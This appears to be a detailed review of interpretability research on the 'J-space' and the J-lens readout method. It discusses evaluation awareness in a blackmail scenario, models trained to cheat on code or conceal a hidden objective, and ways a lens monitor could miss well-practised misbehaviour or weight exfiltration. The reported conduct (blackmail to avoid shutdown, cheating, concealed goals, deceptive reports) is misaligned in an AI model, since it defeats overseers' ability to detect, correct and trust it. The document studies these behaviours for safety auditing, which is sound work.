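The readout also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. To test whether recognising the scenario as artificial affected the model's behaviour, the team chose 28 tokens with related meanings, including "simulation", "mock" and "benchmark". Each had reached the top 20 of the readout somewhere in six versions of the scenario. They removed the lens vectors for these tokens at every position in the workspace layers, then ran each version 30 times.

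The share of runs whose written reasoning described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180, or 7%.

Stated recognition fell partly because removing the lens vector for "fake" makes the model less likely to write "fake". But the model's reasoning suggests that the edit affected more than its wording. In the edited runs, the model treated the shutdown as a real threat, and in a few it concluded that blackmail was its only option. The lens vectors don't point towards writing a threatening email, so the way they are defined doesn't explain the rise in blackmail as easily.

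It is less clear that losing the recognition caused all 13 attempts. Removing 28 directions from more than half of the model's layers is a large edit, and the team compared it only with unedited runs. Some of the removed tokens also have other uses, such as "hypoth", which begins "hypothetical" and could help a model think through consequences. Removing 28 unrelated directions of similar strength would show whether general damage to the model also produces blackmail.

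The team also tried a different kind of edit, suppressing a single SAE feature. The feature was most active on technical prose, so an auditor might have labelled it "scientific writing", but its J-lens readout was "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the texts that activated it included hoaxes and April Fools' papers. The model said it recognised the blackmail test in 28 of 50 runs without the edit and in 10 of 50 with it. This makes it more likely that the model represents the scenario as suspicious, though it doesn't bear on the 13 attempts.

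In the other 167 edited runs the model still didn't attempt blackmail, usually because it reasoned that blackmail is wrong regardless of its situation. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, but probably not the main one. The 7% is also not an estimate of what Sonnet 4.5 would do in a real company, because it comes from six versions of one contrived story and an edit that no ordinary user could make.

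### Scoring recognition of a test

An auditor with thousands of transcripts can't read every token list. Gurnee and colleagues therefore reduced the readout at each position to a single evaluation-awareness score:

score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

The probabilities come from the lens, and the score is an average over the workspace layers. The unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar", provide a baseline for each position.

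They first compared the score with natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. The autoencoder method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in test transcripts of Opus 4.6 as places where the model recognized that it was being tested but didn't say so. The score separated these from a sample of other positions with an AUC of 0.853, so a randomly chosen flagged position scored higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

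That would be less useful in practice than it sounds, because flagged positions are so rare. Suppose the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width. A threshold that caught 77% of the flagged positions would also catch 23% of the rest, so an auditor would have to go through more than 21,000 false alarms to find about 150 flagged positions. The flags come from a tool whose output can be made up, so some of the apparent errors may not be errors.

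As expected, the score rose when the researchers steered the model towards treating a conversation as a test and fell when they steered it the other way. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use also lowered the average score in all eleven sets of tests, though the drop was statistically significant in only eight. But only ten of sixteen sets of evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Either the model didn't recognise the other six as tests, or it did and the score didn't reflect that.

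The score depends heavily on its word list. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested J-lens readouts on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, by using them to predict whether the model would later emit a particular marker. At the start of the assistant's turn, Anthropic's version, which uses two words chosen for Claude, reached a median AUC of 0.531 over four sets of prompts, barely better than guessing. A longer word list raised this to 0.717. On WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, the longer list reached 0.821, while a trained question-answering tool reached 0.562. On another set, neither word list did clearly better than chance. The activations therefore contained useful information that the two-word list mostly missed, so anyone moving the method to a new model should tune the list on cases with known answers.

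Other researchers are taking the lens to situations with more than one model, as in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026).

### Two models trained to misbehave

In the blackmail case, nobody knew beforehand what the model was representing. Models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave give a clearer test, because the auditor can check the readout against a known problem.

MacDiarmid and colleagues made one such model by training it on synthetic documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in real coding environments, where it learned to cheat often and became misaligned more broadly. After later safety training, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as a coding agent.

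Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests to the model at each of these three stages and to a baseline trained without the documents or the reinforcement learning. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "secretly" and "hidden" reached the top ten of the readout. One request was for a function to check credit card numbers, with no test to cheat on. The researchers made the reply begin with "I" and read the activations at that token. The baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the readouts of the other three were full of deception words. The same difference appeared across all 40 requests.

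The signal was already strong after training on the synthetic documents, before any reinforcement learning. Coding practice increased it, and safety training reduced it without removing it. Training on many documents about cheating could make a model associate its own coding with fraud even if it wasn't disposed to cheat, so the words in the readout may not reflect a disposition. To test this, researchers could train a model on documents about how to catch cheats. If "fake" and "secretly" also appeared often in its readout, the signal would reflect the topic of the documents. Researchers could also remove the deception vectors from the cheating model. If it then cheated less, that would be good evidence that the words reflect its disposition.

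The second model, from Marks and colleagues, had a hidden objective. It learned that reward models, the networks that score a model's replies during training, have certain fixed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It also learned to satisfy these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

"Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens at the start of the misaligned model's replies on all three kinds of prompt tested. Some prompts touched on a bias, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, some asked the model about itself, and some had nothing to do with the objective, such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline without the objective. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the misaligned model, so the correction for changing directions made a practical difference here.

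The researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't know them would see them in a list with "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", where "reward" might not stand out. Ranking tokens by how much they rise above the baseline would help, but developers seldom have a copy of their model that is identical except for the problem they're looking for. A fairer test would be to give auditors the readouts without naming the objective and see whether they could work it out, as Marks and colleagues did with other auditing methods.

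### Why a clean readout doesn't clear a model

The cheating model also shows how a clean readout can be misleading. On prompts unrelated to coding, its readout contained no sign of deception at any stage of training, so an auditor who tested it only in conversation would have found nothing wrong.

A second problem is that models can do some things without the J-space, such as breaking lines at the right column. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misbehaviour might also bypass it if training had reinforced the misbehaviour enough. The lens would then be better at catching a plan the model was working out for the first time than a well-practised behaviour. In the cheating model, further coding practice made the signal stronger, so the cheating hadn't begun to bypass the J-space by that point. Taking readouts throughout a longer training run could show whether the signal eventually fades while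 the cheating continues.

Some plans also have no single-token name. A plan to copy a model's weights to an outside server might show up as "copy" and "server", which are ordinary words in a coding session.

The lack of detail mattered when the team gave the J-lens to an automated auditor. The auditor, a copy of Opus 4.6, could ask for the top 25 tokens at any position and had to judge 18 claims about what was happening inside the model in six transcripts. It did about as well as an auditor with natural-language autoencoders on four of the transcripts. In a fifth, the model had seen a reward function that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 42 when a user asked for an odd number. The readout contained "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". The auditor called this suggestive but inconclusive and scored 4.5 out of 10, while the other auditor scored 10.

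In the sixth case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. According to the autoencoder, the model represented the user as Russian before reaching the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian-specific tokens that early, and the auditor using it lost points for reporting this. But the scoring treated the autoencoder's findings as correct, so the auditor would have lost those points even if it was right. The absence of Russian-specific tokens in the J-lens therefore doesn't show which tool was wrong.

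Gurnee and colleagues regard the lens as a useful addition to an auditor's tools and decline to claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient.

### What post-training changes

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, affects where an auditor should look. The team compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base model on a prompt in which a user says they took Tylenol and "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the post-trained model's readout contained "safe" and "safely" when the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. The base model's readout contained "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

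The same happened in nine prompts where a user mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help. Both models' replies expressed sympathy, and words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked high in both readouts during the replies. In the post-trained model, these words also tended to rank high earlier, while it was reading the user's message. An auditor can therefore look for a post-trained model's assessment before it begins to reply, but this is less likely to work on a base model.

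Post-training also seems to make the model monitor its own behaviour. When the system prompt assigned it another character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high at the token that opens the assistant's turn. They didn't when it was playing Claude, or in the base model. The evaluation-awareness score counts "fictional" at the same kind of position, so a user who asks the model to play a pirate could raise the score even when the model isn't being tested.

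In another experiment, the team asked the model to choose between two outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its answer for it, picking the outcome it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT", in capitals, became prominent in the readout. The model didn't voice an objection, and in 88% of cases it went on to argue for the rejected outcome. An auditor who saw only that argument would probably misjudge which outcome the model preferred. When the prewritten answer contained a factual error or attributed an absurd preference to another person, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

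The most striking result, though also the least certain, comes from the test in which a model is told not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. As before, the forbidden concept usually appeared in the readout of both the base and post-trained models. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials with the post-trained model, compared with 17% for the base model, and "damn" appeared in 82%, compared with 30%. Neither appeared in either model when the model was told to think about the concept.

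This looks like a model noticing that it has failed. Gurnee and colleagues offer that interpretation only tentatively, and note that they haven't shown the failure causes the words. The instruction not to think about something might bring up "fail" by itself. These explanations are hard to separate in this experiment because the models almost never suppressed the concept, which leaves few successes to compare with the failures. Telling the model to ignore the concept works somewhat better, so it might provide enough successes for the comparison.

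### Training a model on reflections it never writes

If models reason silently with representations of things they might say, then changing what a model would say if interrupted should change its behavior even when nobody interrupts it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers started with ten thousand tasks from the environments Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning. Claude Haiku 4.5 began each task, and they cut it off at a random turn and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce a good answer, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied them to the task. They then removed the principles and trained the model to write the reflection from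 the task and question alone. The training never rewarded or corrected the model's work on the task itself.

The researchers tested the trained model on two benchmarks without asking it to reflect. In the first, the model took over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted a fake one, and it then had to write a progress report. In the second, the system prompt gave the model a professional role with a concealed instruction to deceive, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to earn larger fees. A language model graded each reply from 0 for full disclosure to 1 for deception. The trained model was much more honest on both.

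The model's readout now contained words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" before it began to reply. To test whether these words caused the improvement, the team removed the lens vectors for the ethics-related words that had risen most, 176 for the first benchmark and 63 for the second.

| Average dishonesty score | Original model | Original, vectors removed | Trained model | Trained, vectors removed |
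|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a fake bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive professional role | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first benchmark, the removal undid most of the improvement and left the original model unchanged, as the workspace account predicts. On the second, the trained model's score rose only to 0.23. The removal also made the original model worse, so part of that rise may be unrelated to what the training added. With the vectors removed from both models, 0.25 of the original 0.33 gap remained. The team suggests that the rest of the improvement depends on words missing from its list or on changes that the lens doesn't capture.

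The unchanged score in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ethics vectors were less active in the original model and removing them was a smaller edit there than in the trained model. A better control would remove equally active but unrelated vectors from the trained model. Training on thousands of honest reflections may also make a model more honest in general, regardless of where the reflections appear. Training another copy on the same reflections, separated from their tasks, would show how much it matters that each reflection is paired with its task.

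After this training, "honest" and "ethical" may fill the readout because the training put them there. Their presence is therefore weak evidence of good conduct unless an auditor has shown that removing them makes the model's conduct worse.

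## Replications on other models and disputes about the interpretation

Most of the evidence that the J-space works as a workspace comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, which nobody outside the company can rerun. Outside researchers can try the same tests on open models, but those models are usually weaker. When a test fails on one of them, the model may lack a workspace, or it may just be bad at the task.

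### A replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Anthropic sent Nanda an early draft of the paper. He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of its experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They fitted the J-lens on 25 texts of 128 tokens, leaving out the first four positions because activations there were unusually large. They had to write new test prompts suited to the model's abilities.

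| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model names from a category | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying a sentence | Moderate success |
| Finding distinct blocks of early, workspace and late layers | Blocks somewhat like Claude's, but less distinct |
| Multilingual prompts | Both the readout and the swap worked |
| Typing errors | Worked |
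| Word associations | Low scores, though related words ranked well above others |
| Multi-hop questions | Swapping the intermediate worked weakly; swapping the answer worked better |
| Rhyming poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda's dataset for the association test was very hard because it accepted only one answer per prompt, so he counts the result as a success. He based that judgement on reading examples, so it deserves less weight than the multilingual result. He also thought the middle layers of Qwen looked more like two or three overlapping bands than a single workspace.

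The multi-hop result matters most. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate idea worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected if the model computes one and then the other. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked better at every layer. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy because, for pairs such as France and Paris, the vector for Paris may be close to the vector for France plus a general direction for capital cities. The model would then not need a second step.

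Nanda says he replicated the paper's core claims. That seems fair for reports and multilingual concepts, but his multi-hop test doesn't show that Qwen reasons with intermediate ideas it hasn't written out. Gong and colleagues provide somewhat better support, since exchanging phrase vectors in their experiments moved open models' answers in the expected direction. Nanda says the poetry and arithmetic failures may be due to mistakes by his team or to the model's limits. He advises others to check first that a model can answer the questions without writing out its reasoning.

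### Words for a procedure

Some Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary stand for a whole phrase, so the J-lens can identify ideas in Qwen that it can't identify in a model with a mostly English vocabulary. Nanda and his colleagues noticed four such tokens, with meanings like "what does it mean" and "this sentence". These tokens appeared after lines of unclear genre, such as "the drummer boy marched in line" followed by a line break, and "song" or "poem" appeared soon afterwards. When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the four tokens became much less prominent and the genre appeared earlier.

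To test whether the model used these tokens, the team pushed activations away from the tokens' vectors. They sampled 50 replies to each of six prompts, two each for puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unedited model explained the pun, while one edited reply praised eggs as a nutritious breakfast. The edit made the model recognise the kind of text it was given less often.

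Nanda calls these results preliminary. The team chose prompts where the four tokens were prominent. Removing the vectors did little, and editing a single position did nothing. A strong push can also damage a model in ways that happen to affect jokes. If the result holds up, the lens can sometimes show a procedure a model is about to carry out, as well as the facts it is working with. It would also mean that two models with the same internal concepts can give different readouts because their vocabularies differ.

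### Smaller trials and other model families

In the *J-Space* reproduction on Gemma 3 4B, "spiders" was at the top of the readout from layer 22 to layer 24, and words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25. This is the right order for a two-step answer, but the author made no edits of his own, so the result doesn't show that the model used either step.

Forum users have also tried the public lenses, with mixed results. One told a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to copy a sentence while thinking of ocean creatures for the first part and land animals for the rest. The readouts shifted at roughly the right place, but "pretending" and "concealed" also appeared at the word "drawer" for no obvious reason. Another user repeated the swap of "Spanish" for "French" and got a continuation in French, contrary to Anthropic's result with Sonnet 4.5. One trial can't overturn Anthropic's result,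 and the model could have continued in French because the swap was too strong for it.

A third user ran a more careful test on Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered questions that came with a misleading hint, and the user tried to tell from the lens readout whether it had followed the hint without saying so. On 282 held-out examples, the lens did no better than counting words in the transcript. An auditor would want to make this comparison before relying on a lens score, because the lens can score well just by picking up differences already visible in the text.

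Later papers cover more architectures. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) examined nine models that process images as well as text, from the Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3 families. All nine had a middle band that resembled the workspace layers and differed from the layers before and after it. The final predicted token also became easier to read inside the band, but this finding is partly circular because the researchers used readout profiles to help decide where each band began and ended. The paper recommends using several indicators.

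*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) applies the J-lens to Mamba models, which carry information from token to token in a running state instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. The title suggests that the residual stream supports the readout while the running state serves as memory. If so, a lens fitted only to the residual stream could miss content the model is storing for later.

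In ordinary transformers, the J-lens sometimes adds little to the logit lens. *MicroLens* (2026) took two-step questions that a model had answered correctly after writing out its reasoning, and looked for the answer at earlier tokens. On questions that required recalling facts, the logit lens ranked the answer first at least once in 89% of cases. The J-lens did so in 92%, usually at the same layer or one or two layers earlier. On puzzles about ordering, the rates were 7% and 5%, below those for a plausible wrong answer. The model seems to have worked out the order while writing.

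Edits made with older lenses can also change a model's answers, which counts against treating the J-lens as the only way to access the workspace. Li and colleagues weakened the right answer to two-hop questions with logit-lens edits, and Gurnee and colleagues redirected some answers with both older lenses, though less often than with the J-lens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in stating that the older lenses are largely useless for interventions.

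Few studies test all five workspace criteria on another company's model, and little work appears to examine how a J-space develops during pretraining. Gurnee and colleagues found workspace-like structure in Sonnet 4.5's base model, so later assistant training doesn't create it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues saw synergy in the middle layers develop gradually in Pythia-1B. Applying the J-lens and a set of swaps to the same training checkpoints would show whether reportable content and flexible reasoning appear together. If the model could report concepts long before it could reason with them, the two abilities would seem less likely to come from a single workspace.

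### What the J-space leaves out

Reasoning about "the dog chased the cat" requires knowing which animal did the chasing. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space contains this kind of information by training linear probes to identify a participant's role from activations at the end of each sentence. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Probe reads from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
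|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Remainder | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace of equal rank | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

More flexible probes didn't raise the J-space above the random subspace. The models clearly represent the roles, but almost entirely outside the J-space.

This result follows partly from the definition of the J-space, because a sum of vectors for "dog", "cat" and "chase" is the same whichever animal does the chasing. Butlin and colleagues had suggested that the real workspace might include separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on, which the J-lens would miss. The probe result fits that suggestion, but it would look the same if roles were part of automatic processing. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could swap the role information in the remainder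 and ask the model several different questions about the event. If all the answers changed to match, the roles would be as available as the country in the France-to-China test.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an edit whose effect came entirely from the remainder, the part of the activation outside the J-space component. The model had to accept or reject something in light of a certificate in the text, and without any effective edit it accepted 46.7% of the time. Swapping only the J-space component at the certificate left acceptance between 45.0% and 46.7%. Swapping only the remainder reduced it to zero, as did swapping the whole activation. This held whether the researchers defined the component with 5 lens vectors or 200, so using too few vectors doesn't explain the result. The readout at that position consisted of words such as "but" and "instead", which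 suggests the lens was picking up how the model would phrase its reply.

The clamp that Gurnee and colleagues used on two-hop questions would also be useful in the certificate task. If holding the J-space fixed at later positions prevented the remainder swap from changing the decision, the evidence could still be passing through a workspace after the certificate. If the decision still changed, the model would be weighing the evidence without that workspace. Calling that weighing automatic wouldn't defend the workspace account, because Gurnee and colleagues define automatic cognition only as whatever doesn't need to flow through the J-space, as the blogger thezvi points out in *No Space Like J-Space*.

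*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by training models for the purpose. Each model learns to answer questions about people, objects and locations. Some questions need only one record, while others require combining records. The researchers trained four main models and variants of them, including one where a single module reads every record. They fixed the edit location and the measures before evaluating the main models. By contrast, Anthropic's team had to find a workspace in a finished model and choose a tool for it at the same time.

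### The deflationary explanation

A more basic objection is that training a network to predict words would produce strong word-aligned directions anyway. On this view, the J-lens finds such directions because researchers built it to find them, and calling them a workspace adds nothing. One forum critic expects the lens to show a buffer of words the model might soon write. In one Anthropic example, Claude Opus 4.6 falsifies performance data, and the early readout includes "improved", the next word in the text.

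Nanda describes how training could align a model's direction for a concept with its direction for the matching word. The many circuits that write or read "basketball" need to use the same direction for it, but any direction would work. Only a few of these circuits are active on any given text, and training nudges them in a somewhat arbitrary direction. Most of the nudges cancel out over many texts. But if they all lean slightly towards the direction that makes the model say "basketball", that common part accumulates, and the shared direction ends up close to the word's. Nanda offers this as a reason why the lens can find a shared working memory. A sceptic can accept this explanation and still say it describes a convenient code for words.

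*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) makes clear how much follows from the averaging. How strongly the lens weights a direction v depends on three quantities:

weight of v ∝ a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect on the final layer, ρ_τ(v) is how consistent the effect is between nearer and more distant later positions, and ρ_c(v) is how consistent it is between texts. Suppose one direction has an average effect of 10 and a consistency between texts of 0.1, while another has an effect of 2 and a consistency of 0.9. If both are equally consistent across positions, the second gets the greater weight, 1.8 against 1. The lens selects directions with large and steady effects, and the paper proves that these directions may account for an arbitrarily small share of the variance in activations.

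That weakens one of the more striking findings, that J-space components have large effects although they make up only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. A method that selects for influence and ignores variance could easily produce this result. Butlin and colleagues make a similar point about broadcasting. Lens vectors may affect unusually many parts of the model because the lens selects vectors with large internal effects, even if each vector acts through a different route.

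The word-promoting effect is also very common. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) added lens vectors to 19 language models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, the edit made the matching word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. Qwen3-8B reached only 52% at the same relative depth, but 98.7% when the researchers made the edit later. They also predicted what would happen to all the other words from the overlap between vectors:

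change in the score of word t ∝ v_t · v_s, where s is the added word

These predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured changes, compared with at most 0.04 when the researchers shuffled the words. This supports the deflationary view insofar as it shows that even small models have lens vectors that promote their words. It also confirms that overlap between vectors can move the scores of related words, so swap tests need to control for that overlap.

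The naming test can't settle the dispute, but some of the other edits are evidence against a mechanism that only promotes words. The strongest are the two insertions of 63 into the three-step sum, which led to different answers, and the early removal of "France", which made the model worse at avoiding the word. Nanda finds the choice between repeating and switching especially hard to explain as word promotion, because representing "switch" at a full stop would not help a model that is only predicting the next word.

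Selectivity is harder to interpret. In Anthropic's tests, removing the most active J-space content nearly eliminated multi-step reasoning, while the model still wrote fluently and answered many simpler questions. *J-Space* notes that stronger ablations, or ablations in later layers, can also damage coherence. Another forum critic suggests that the difference between tasks may depend on which ones use representations that happen to match single words, or which ones have a backup copy of the information. Either reason might explain why the model can still continue a Spanish text after the swap, even if there is no division between deliberate and automatic processing.

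One way to test the critic's idea is to compare models. If word-aligned directions explained everything, an intermediate swap should easily redirect any model that can answer two-hop questions and whose lens vectors reliably promote their words. If some open models meet both conditions but still give the original answer after the swap, word alignment is not enough, and researchers could look for what else the redirectable models have.

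Nanda suggests a simpler explanation for the effect of the blackmail edit, which is that removing "fake" and "fictional" may stop the model from writing that it is being tested, and the absence of that statement could change what it does next. He still expects the edit to have some direct effect. About 52 of the 180 unedited runs didn't describe the scenario as a test, and none of them led to blackmail. At the edited model's rate of 7%, about four of them would have led to blackmail. This comparison is only suggestive, because the runs that didn't mention a test may differ from the others in other ways.

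### Does "global workspace" fit?

The intermediate edits make it hard to dismiss the J-space as a list of upcoming words, but many kinds of shared memory could pass those tests. Nanda prefers the terms "cognitive space" and "working memory". He is convinced that models have such a space and that the J-lens reads it better than the logit lens does. He is somewhat convinced that the J-lens is useful in audits. He has no strong opinion on the comparison with neuroscience, which he considers the least interesting of the paper's claims.

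Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space functions much like a global workspace. Besides the properties Anthropic's team tested, they point out that information moves into the J-space on demand, such as the length of a line when somebody asks for it. They are also impressed that nobody designed the J-space. In their view, a global workspace may be a general solution for any system that must chain reasoning steps, reuse intermediate results and report on its own processing. They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it gives their hypothesis a form researchers can test mechanistically.

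They suggested further tests from their own field, such as trace conditioning, in which an animal learns that one signal predicts another after a gap of a second or two. According to their theory, this learning requires conscious access. Jack Lindsey of the Anthropic team proposed a version for language models, in which "violin" at the start of a sequence means that "river" will come at the end, with distracting words in between. In preliminary results, removing J-space content impaired the model's completions when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. If more thorough tests confirm this, it will be evidence that the J-space helps carry information across a delay. Attention can also retrieve "violin" directly from its original position, so an obvious control is to check whether equally large edits outside the J-space also harm the long-gap completions.

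Dehaene and Naccache's main reservation is about recurrence. In the brain, signals that loop between regions keep a representation active, and activity continues even when there is nothing to respond to. A transformer sends each token through its layers once and computes nothing between passes. Dehaene and Naccache note that this difference is narrowed because the layers run in sequence, so depth can substitute for time, as when 21, 42 and 49 appear one after another. They also note that each token the model writes becomes input, which creates a loop for as long as it keeps writing.

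Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a single pass through the model has no direct counterpart to the brain's recurrent loops and long-range connections, and they look for the workspace's functions in the succession of layers. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which sets out a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, accepts that reading and says that the model's depth plays the role of time, but adds that a result from a single pass can't by itself establish the recurrence that several theories of consciousness require.

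Some transformers do have recurrence. Looped transformers run the same layers several times before producing a token, and *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the J-lens to these models. In Ouro-2.6B, the J-space held about five words at once, both before and after fine-tuning on about 8.3 million reasoning examples. To insert a concept, the researchers had to maintain the edit through every remaining loop. This may mean that the model rebuilds the workspace's content from the input on each loop, since a single edit would probably have lasted if the loops simply sustained that content. After fine-tuning, a measure of whether language information entered the J-space only when a task called for it fell from 0.25 to zero.

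The absence of separate modules is a bigger problem for the name, because the classical workspace exists to connect them. Gurnee and colleagues say that they have no evidence of clearly separated modules outside the J-space. They also think that many of the theory's architectural requirements may be peculiar to humans. Butlin and colleagues agree with that and don't object to the name, but they want to be clear about which claim the evidence supports. They distinguish three claims, each stronger than the one before:

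- **A privileged set:** some representations can be reported, controlled and used flexibly.
- **A privileged stream:** these representations form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that govern what enters it and what it affects.
- **A workspace in the classical sense:** the stream also connects specialised modules through a bottleneck, sends the same information to all of them, and helps determine what enters next.

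Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence for the first claim strong. The second could be false even if the first is true. In their hypothetical example, some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, and the two groups might have little influence on each other. Both groups could still lead to words, so the J-lens would find them all.

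They see three signs of a unified stream. The J-space appears to have limited capacity, earlier contents shape later ones when the model reasons, and some attention heads copy J-space vectors more strongly and faithfully than other vectors. They don't find the last sign conclusive, because the evidence for it consists of averages and each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space. Nobody has yet explained how information enters the J-space. To investigate this, an experiment could fill the J-space with one topic and measure whether unrelated concepts then need stronger input to enter. If a single mechanism controls entry, the existing contents should affect how easily any new concept enters, whether it is a number or an animal.

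The classical idea of broadcasting is unclear when applied to a language model. In a brain made of modules, broadcasting means sending the same content to every module. A language model may consist of many circuits of very different sizes, with no definite list of recipients. Butlin and colleagues accept that J-space contents influence many later computations, but they regard this as different from broadcasting in some standard versions of the theory. Dehaene and Naccache worry less about such differences in implementation because they think function is what matters.

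### What the parties say about experience

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, who equate consciousness with access to the workspace, expect the "hard problem" of subjective experience to dissolve as scientists explain how the brain processes conscious information. On their view, Claude already has many of the ingredients of consciousness. They add that it lacks a lasting memory of events and a body that produces pleasure and pain, so any sense of self it had would be very different from a human's.

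Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that interpretability research has found. They only modestly raise their estimate that the models are conscious, because experience may depend on living cells, bodily senses or some other unidentified condition. They also consider it possible that conscious access matters morally even without experience. Nanda says the paper changed his views little on either consciousness or moral status. Hoel rejects the inference to consciousness.
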